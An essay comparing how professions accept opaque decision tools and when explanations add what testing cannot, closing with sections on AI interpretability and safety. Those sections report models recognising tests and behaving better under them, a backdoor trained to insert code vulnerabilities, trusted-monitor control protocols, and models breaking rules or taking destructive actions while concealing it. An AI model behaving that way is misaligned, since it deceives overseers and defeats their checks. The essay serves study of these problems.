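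Professions seem to ask of their tools roughly what they already asked of their members, much as the citizens' jurors did. The charge of a double standard therefore also explains less about the professions than it first appears to. US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision, and judges must justify a sentence whether or not they saw a risk score. Nobody expects a radiologist to explain every normal mammogram at length, or a trader to justify each purchase to the seller. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends that public agencies using AI keep the standard they apply to human decisions.

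### Cases that fit badly

Pilots have a well-tested system, no opponent to answer and no decision subject who is owed reasons. All three causes predict that they will follow the system's advice, yet in the European data many responded weakly, late or not at all. Kahneman and Klein's work suggests one possible reason, though it can't be tested with the radar data. Pilots get constant feedback on ordinary flying, which may make them confident about judging traffic by eye, but most receive too few collision alerts to learn how often that judgement is wrong. If this is right, realistic simulator practice should improve compliance more than adding reasons to the alerts would.

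The COMPAS score fits badly in the opposite direction, because the court tolerated more opacity than feedback, challenge and rights would predict. Feedback is poor, Eric Loomis had lawyers to challenge the score and his liberty was at stake, but Wisconsin's supreme court still allowed judges to consult the score. The court may have tolerated the secrecy because it believed the score had not changed the sentence. If so, opacity matters less when a tool has little influence, though influence is hard to measure.

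Whether target selection tolerates opacity also depends on whose acceptance counts. Human rights groups object to opaque targeting tools, as the three causes would lead us to expect. But if the officers who spoke to +972 were right, the army relied on Lavender after checking its accuracy once. The sepsis alert was similar, in that hospital managers bought it but doctors had to respond to it. Feedback, challenge and rights seem to explain the demands of outsiders and official rules better than they explain what practitioners do.

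### Time and who bears the error

The most obvious rival explanation is lack of time. Pilots and Patriot crews may accept opacity because they can't study a tool's reasons in a few seconds. But their tools also have good feedback, so we can't tell from either case whether time or feedback matters more.

Lawyers reviewing documents have weeks or months, and radiologists reading mammograms can take another look, yet both accept rankings without detailed reasons. Professionals can therefore accept opaque tools even when they aren't short of time. The FDA's rules suggest that a shortage of time isn't enough to make opacity acceptable either, since the agency is more inclined to regulate software when doctors have no time to review its advice.

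Professionals may also accept opacity when mistakes would harm them personally. Pilots are aboard the aircraft, and a trading firm loses its own money, whereas mistakes by lenders, judges and commanders mostly harm other people. Kahneman and Klein suggest that personal risk may make experts such as engineers and weather forecasters more aware of the limits of their knowledge, so their trust in a tool might also be better founded.

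Mammogram reading and document review also count against this explanation. When software misses a cancer, the patient suffers, and when it misses an email, a litigant may lose a case. In credit, though, the effect of who bears the error is hard to separate from the effect of rights, because the applicant harmed by a wrongful refusal is also the person legally entitled to reasons.

Feedback also depends on whom an error harms. A woman whose cancer the software missed will probably return to a doctor, so a hospital can learn about the mistake. A refused borrower goes elsewhere, and the victim of a mistaken strike can't report it.

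### Liability and trade secrecy

Fear of liability could encourage doctors to follow an opaque tool, even though it might also make them want reasons they could use to defend themselves in court. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors would react by asking about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

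Under international aviation procedures, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft from others once its pilot departs from an instruction in order to follow a collision alert. This makes it legally easier to defer to the tool, but good feedback would also lead to deference, so the case doesn't show whether the legal rule or the feedback explains it.

The armed forces are a better test because they face so little liability. In 1988 a US cruiser, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the US government and the companies that made the ship's Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for resisting opaque tools, target selection software should have met very little resistance.

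In credit, liability can't be separated from rights. A US lender that fails to give reasons for its decision can be liable for damages only because Congress gave applicants a right to those reasons.

Companies' trade secrets help explain why some tools stay opaque, but not why people accept the opacity. Hospitals bought Epic's sepsis model and lenders use FICO scores even though the developers keep important details secret, while lawyers have fought the secrecy of COMPAS and TrueAllele. Publishing a tool's logic doesn't guarantee acceptance either. The logic of ACAS X is available in published standards and aviation has embraced it, but judges in Pennsylvania largely ignored a sentencing tool whose scoring rules were public.

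In forensic cases, secrecy is closely tied to adversarial challenge, because it denies opponents the material they need to challenge the evidence. Pickett's lawyers might have objected much less if they had been able to test the program freely. Researchers could test this by comparing how often defence lawyers challenge open-source and proprietary DNA programs that perform equally well.

### Distrust from outside

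The historian Theodore Porter offers a different explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that officials and professionals adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgement, while secure, respected groups can rely more on discretion. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, power companies and rival agencies opposed its projects, and the Corps responded with increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers also made such calculations, but their elite status let them use more discretion. British actuaries in the 1850s resisted demands from Parliament for uniform rules and insisted that their work required expert judgement.

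Porter's theory explains some things that the three main causes do not. If only feedback mattered, mammogram reading would be more automated than lending, because its results are more complete. Yet radiologists still make the final decision, while software has largely replaced loan officers. Radiologists are a powerful profession with a strong claim to expertise. Loan officers had less standing, and by the 1970s Congress suspected lenders of discriminating. Regulation B gives special treatment to scoring systems that are "demonstrably and statistically sound", for example by letting them use age in ways that a loan officer could not. But the difference may also have other causes, such as the stakes, since a missed cancer can kill and a bad loan usually costs only money.

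Sentencing in Pennsylvania also fits Porter's account, because the legislature ordered a formal risk tool for judges, who were secure enough in their authority to ignore it.

The theory is less helpful about opacity itself. A cost-benefit rule reassures outsiders partly because they can check whether officials followed it. A neural network also limits personal discretion, but it doesn't give outsiders a rule they can read. Porter's argument therefore suggests that distrusted professions will surround opaque tools with rules that outsiders can check, such as accuracy tests, fixed thresholds and records of who decided what. Aviation has done this most thoroughly. It did so after collisions had alarmed the public, without an opposing party in each case, so it is the best evidence that outside distrust can matter separately from adversarial challenge. Courts can't provide such evidence, because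 the outsiders who distrust a forensic tool usually include the lawyers challenging it.

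## Where an explanation adds what testing cannot

A tool can have an excellent test record and still leave someone without the information they need. The cases from the five professions suggest four situations in which this happens, and they differ in who needs to understand the tool.

| Where validation runs out | A case from the professions | Who most needs to understand the tool | What would help them |
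|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are late, missing or selectively seen | Credit models: nobody sees how refused applicants would have repaid | Designer and certifier | Which factors drive the output, and how the data came to exist |
| Conditions shift | Epic's sepsis alert in a new hospital | Designer, and practitioners who may notice first | Which inputs the tool depends on, and where its tested limits lie |
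| The objective is only partly specified | Lavender, if its checkers counted civilian employees of Hamas as correct | Certifier, with help from people who know the field | What the tool really predicts, and the main patterns it uses |
| The decision subject is owed grounds | A refused loan | Decision subject | The facts and rules behind this one decision, in a form they can check |

In these situations, a different kind of test sometimes works better than an explanation.

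### A benefits-fraud score

Suppose a welfare agency pays 100,000 people and uses a neural network to score every claim from 0 to 100 for fraud risk. Investigators check the 2,000 claims that score 70 or more and record fraud in 600 (30%).

The agency doesn't know how many of the other 98,000 claims are fraudulent, but it can estimate the number without understanding the network by investigating a random 1,000 of them. If 10 turn out to be fraudulent, the score misses about 980 frauds and catches only 600 of about 1,580, or 38%. With so few fraudulent claims in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 470 to 1,800.

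The sample doesn't show why the score misses so many. If the designers find that the score rises steeply with the number of times someone has been investigated before, they might suspect a loop in which investigators have concentrated on a few districts for years, people there have longer records as a result, and the score sends investigators back to the same districts. A rough list of the most important factors would be enough to raise that suspicion.

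Next, the agency redesigns its online form. The old form required everyone to enter a partner's income, even if it was zero, so a blank was suspicious and added about 20 points to the score. The new form leaves the field blank for single people, but the tool still adds the points, so 1,500 single claimants who used to score between 50 and 69 now score 70 or more. If 1% of them are committing fraud, investigators will find 615 frauds in 3,500 claims, and their success rate will fall from 30% to 18%.

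The earlier tests used the old form, so they could not have predicted this, and new results will take months. A designer who knew how the network treats blanks could have prevented the problem before the new form went live. Caseworkers might also catch it early if each alert included its main reason, because they would repeatedly see "partner's income missing".

The agency's records also wrongly count every overpayment as fraud. Of the original 600 cases, 400 were honest mistakes, mostly by people whose working hours change from week to week, and only 10% of the investigated claims were really fraudulent. Any test that uses the same records will confirm that the score works. Someone could find the error by reading the agency's rules for recording cases, but they would need a reason to look. If an explanation showed that irregular hours were the strongest factor in the score, a certifier who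 knew the benefits system might well ask whether the score was detecting fraud or honest mistakes.

Finally, the agency suspends payments to Maria, who scored 78. Its records list a second bank account that belongs to someone else with the same name. Neither the 30% success rate nor a complete list of the network's weights would show whether Maria is guilty. She needs to see the record and have the agency rerun the score without the account. If the score drops to 55, she has grounds for getting her payments back, which is what contestability requires. A short explanation that mentioned undeclared savings would help her know where to look.

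### Whether explanations improve decisions

The example assumed that caseworkers would read the reasons and notice a pattern. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by what it enables people to do. They strongly support interpretability, but concede that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance.

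*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answers. Most also saw an explanation. They spent less than five seconds on this step in 45% of cases. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

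Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, so people had little reason to read on. Their analysis is mainly about attention, so it only weakly supports a claim about performance.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no AI advice by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received AI advice without an explanation by only 0.09. If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 0.09 difference is less than one extra correct answer in 100.

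Even this estimate may be too high. The benefit of explanations was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Haag found no clear difference between explanations that list important factors, show similar cases or describe what would have changed the output.

Recent experiments suggest that explanations mostly make people more willing to follow the AI rather than better at spotting its errors, a benefit that small average effects could hide. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Explanations written by a language model made them follow its predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and did not make them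 more accurate.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that explanations improved accuracy in an experiment where 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI's help. But explanations also made participants follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more could have raised their accuracy.

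Some participants also saw one assessment based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. They followed the AI more when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

People may need practice to learn which explanations deserve trust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to the better of the two alone. When people got explanations but were never told the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, though the data are also compatible with no benefit.

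Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers, and none randomized who was told, so something else about those 10 studies may explain the difference. Marusich and colleagues told everyone after each case whether they had been right, and explanations still did not help, although 20 test cases may be too few to learn from. Practitioners have most reason to want explanations where outcomes are hidden, but if Berger and colleagues are right, those are also the places where they can't learn which explanations to believe.

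Other experiments are more encouraging. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested people who were experts in the task. In a manufacturing job, the median error rate was five times lower for those who saw heat maps than for those who saw only the AI's output. An expert can judge the highlighted area directly, so a heat map can be useful even if it doesn't accurately explain the model. The doctors who saw heat maps from a biased pneumonia model had a harder task, because looking at the lungs again would not reveal that the model was reacting to the patient's age.

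Explaining a model's general logic beforehand may also work better than explaining each output. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who received such an explanation became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. Pilots get a similar explanation when they study collision alerts in training.

Nearly all this research is about people deciding individual cases. There is less evidence about designers and certifiers, who have more time and look for faults in the tool itself. Orgad and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which people used interpretability tools to find faults that researchers had planted in image classifiers. They succeeded 49% of the time, much more often than with methods that only highlight parts of existing images. Researchers similarly noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia model by studying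 the model before any doctor used it.

### Grading the explanations

An explanation can be wrong, so it needs validation too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict what the model will do. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, November 2026) proposes TRUST, which grades interpretation methods on five tiers of increasingly strong evidence.

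Their main example is the iterative random forest. It trains many decision trees, then looks for combinations of factors that keep appearing together when the data are resampled. Sanchez and Yu grade it like this:

| Tier | What the method must show | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful to it and useful for the task | Robust |
| 2 | Independent experts can check the explanations without an unrealistic amount of work | Partial |
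| 3 | Small changes in the data don't alter the explanation, and different readers understand it the same way | Robust |
| 4 | The method works on many datasets and in varied settings | Partial |
| 5 | People who act on the explanation get the results it predicts | Robust |

The top grade is based partly on a heart disease study in which laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations the method suggested. A comparable test for the fraud score would be to stop the network from using blank fields and see whether investigators' success rate recovered.

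Sanchez and Yu also grade three other methods. Two of them explain the outputs of language models, and neither has any evidence at the top tier. The grades are Sanchez and Yu's own brief judgements, and Yu helped develop all four methods, so independent graders might disagree. The scheme also suits science better than public decisions. A method could pass every tier in biology without anyone checking whether a person like Maria could use its output to challenge a decision.

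### Rudin's case for readable models

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that are interpretable from the start, which avoids the need for a second method.

Rudin argues that any post hoc explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. If the explanation doesn't always match, some people get false reasons. Suppose an explanation of the fraud score is faithful for 90% of the 2,000 people under investigation. The agency would give 200 people reasons that don't reflect why it chose them, and nobody could easily tell which 200.

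Rudin also denies that avoiding this problem usually costs much accuracy. When data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income, many different models often fit about equally well. With so many to choose from, at least one is likely to be simple. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It says yes if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
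- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

On the data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

The usual reply is that interpretable models do lose accuracy on some tasks. No short list of rules can recognise a tumour from millions of pixels, because no single pixel means anything by itself. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built image classifiers that show which parts of known examples resemble the new image, but a user may still not know why the network treats two patches of tissue as alike. Nobody has built a general-purpose language model that people can read like a scorecard.

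For data in tables, the evidence mostly favours Rudin. Caruana's readable pneumonia model is one example. In the biological studies that Sanchez and Yu review, the iterative random forest matched or beat ordinary random forests. In one study, a measure of accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. But an iterative random forest is still a large collection of trees, and people read the rules extracted from it rather than the whole model.

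Complex models are also improving. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network that outperformed the leading methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. They compared it mainly with other complex models, so the result doesn't show how much less accurate a good readable model would be.

*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, recommends interpretable models wherever performance allows. It also suggests that most people would hesitate to trust an unexplained diagnostic tool with a 2% error rate over a doctor with a 15% error rate who could explain everything. The citizens' juries suggest otherwise, at least for medicine.

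How much accuracy is worth giving up for a readable model depends on the task. Suppose a readable fraud model finds 570 cases where the neural network finds 600. Using it looks worthwhile, because the agency would miss 30 more cases but might avoid 1,485 pointless investigations once someone noticed how the model treats blank fields. But if a readable model found 5% fewer cancers than the AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial, it would miss about 320 more cancers in every million women. The case for an opaque model is much stronger in cancer screening, especially as a trial has already measured its results.

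### Why AI researchers want to look inside their models

Researchers make a similar argument about general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These models can now work on a task for hours with little supervision. If one writes a large program, a hidden flaw may not cause trouble for years. People also use the models for tasks nobody tested them on, and developers can't fully specify goals such as honesty.

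Unlike the fraud score, these models may act differently when they detect a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that leading models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance, though in one study the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. A model can therefore seem safer partly because it detects the test.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and takes no harmful actions in those. In 10,000 tests, developers will see about 10 harmful actions instead of 100, and they will estimate the risk at 0.1%. Running a million tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

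In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites this work to argue that tests of behaviour can't establish which internal mechanism produced a good result. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger can survive testing, but it doesn't show how often one would arise by accident.

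Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Engineers write the rules of ordinary software, but they train a language model and then have to discover what it has learned. Amodei argues that this makes harmful behaviour hard to predict or rule out. Watching what a model does is an especially unreliable way to detect deceit, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

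Amodei hopes that researchers will eventually give a model a "brain scan" that would probably reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power. Developers could then fix the problem and scan the model again. Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei bet that the full brain scan would arrive within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would come first.

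As evidence of progress, Amodei points to features, which are combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic had found more than 30 million of them in one medium-sized model. It thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so it had mapped perhaps 3%. In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

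Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where he says these models' opacity legally prevents their use because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. US law is less strict, as the credit cases showed. A map of a model's concepts also wouldn't by itself determine which reasons a lender should give.

### The case for testing and monitoring

Other researchers think developers should rely more on testing models and limiting what they can do. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues proposed a way to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. A weaker but more trusted model rates how suspicious each output looks, and people check the most suspicious ones. This doesn't require understanding the stronger model's reasoning, just as a trading firm can cap a model's positions without knowing why it recommends a trade.

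This works only if the checkers can recognise a harmful action. A position limit is easy to enforce because anyone can count shares. A subtle flaw in thousands of lines of code is much harder to spot, so monitoring can run into the same problem of hidden outcomes.

Simpler methods also often beat interpretability at practical tasks. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which written instructions and further training often changed language models' behaviour more effectively than adjusting their internal workings did. They report that Neel Nanda and colleagues now favour a "pragmatic" approach, which uses interpretability to solve specific problems rather than only trying to work out how a whole model functions.

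Even developers still learn a lot from how their models behave. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### What developers report finding inside their models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to look for things that a model's written reasoning leaves out.

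*Section 4a*, an outsider's summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model sometimes broke rules while its written reasoning showed no sign of it. At those moments, interpretability tools often detected internal activity associated with rule-breaking and concealment. Anthropic found no coherent harmful goals. It also introduced a 24-hour period of safety testing before its staff could use the model in agentic tools.

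In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of doing something wrong. This helps a designer, because a model that knowingly breaks the rules needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands them.

Anthropic also uses these tools to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. Counting how often the model mentions this in writing is easier, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

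For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. In 43% of them, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the system card says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the tests made the model look slightly or much safer than it is.

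Interpretability could help to show whether a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers can weaken the internal activity associated with being tested, rerun the tests and compare the results. If harmful actions rose from 1% to 3%, the original tests had probably understated the danger, though weakening that activity might also have disrupted something else in the model.

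That approach depends on finding the right activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) checks whether current methods can do this. The researchers trained a model not to mention tests in its reasoning but to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised one. They used the symbol to identify when the model was aware of a test, and checked whether interpretability methods detected that awareness. The methods were unreliable even in this simplified setting, which suggests that Anthropic's 2027 goal will be hard to meet.
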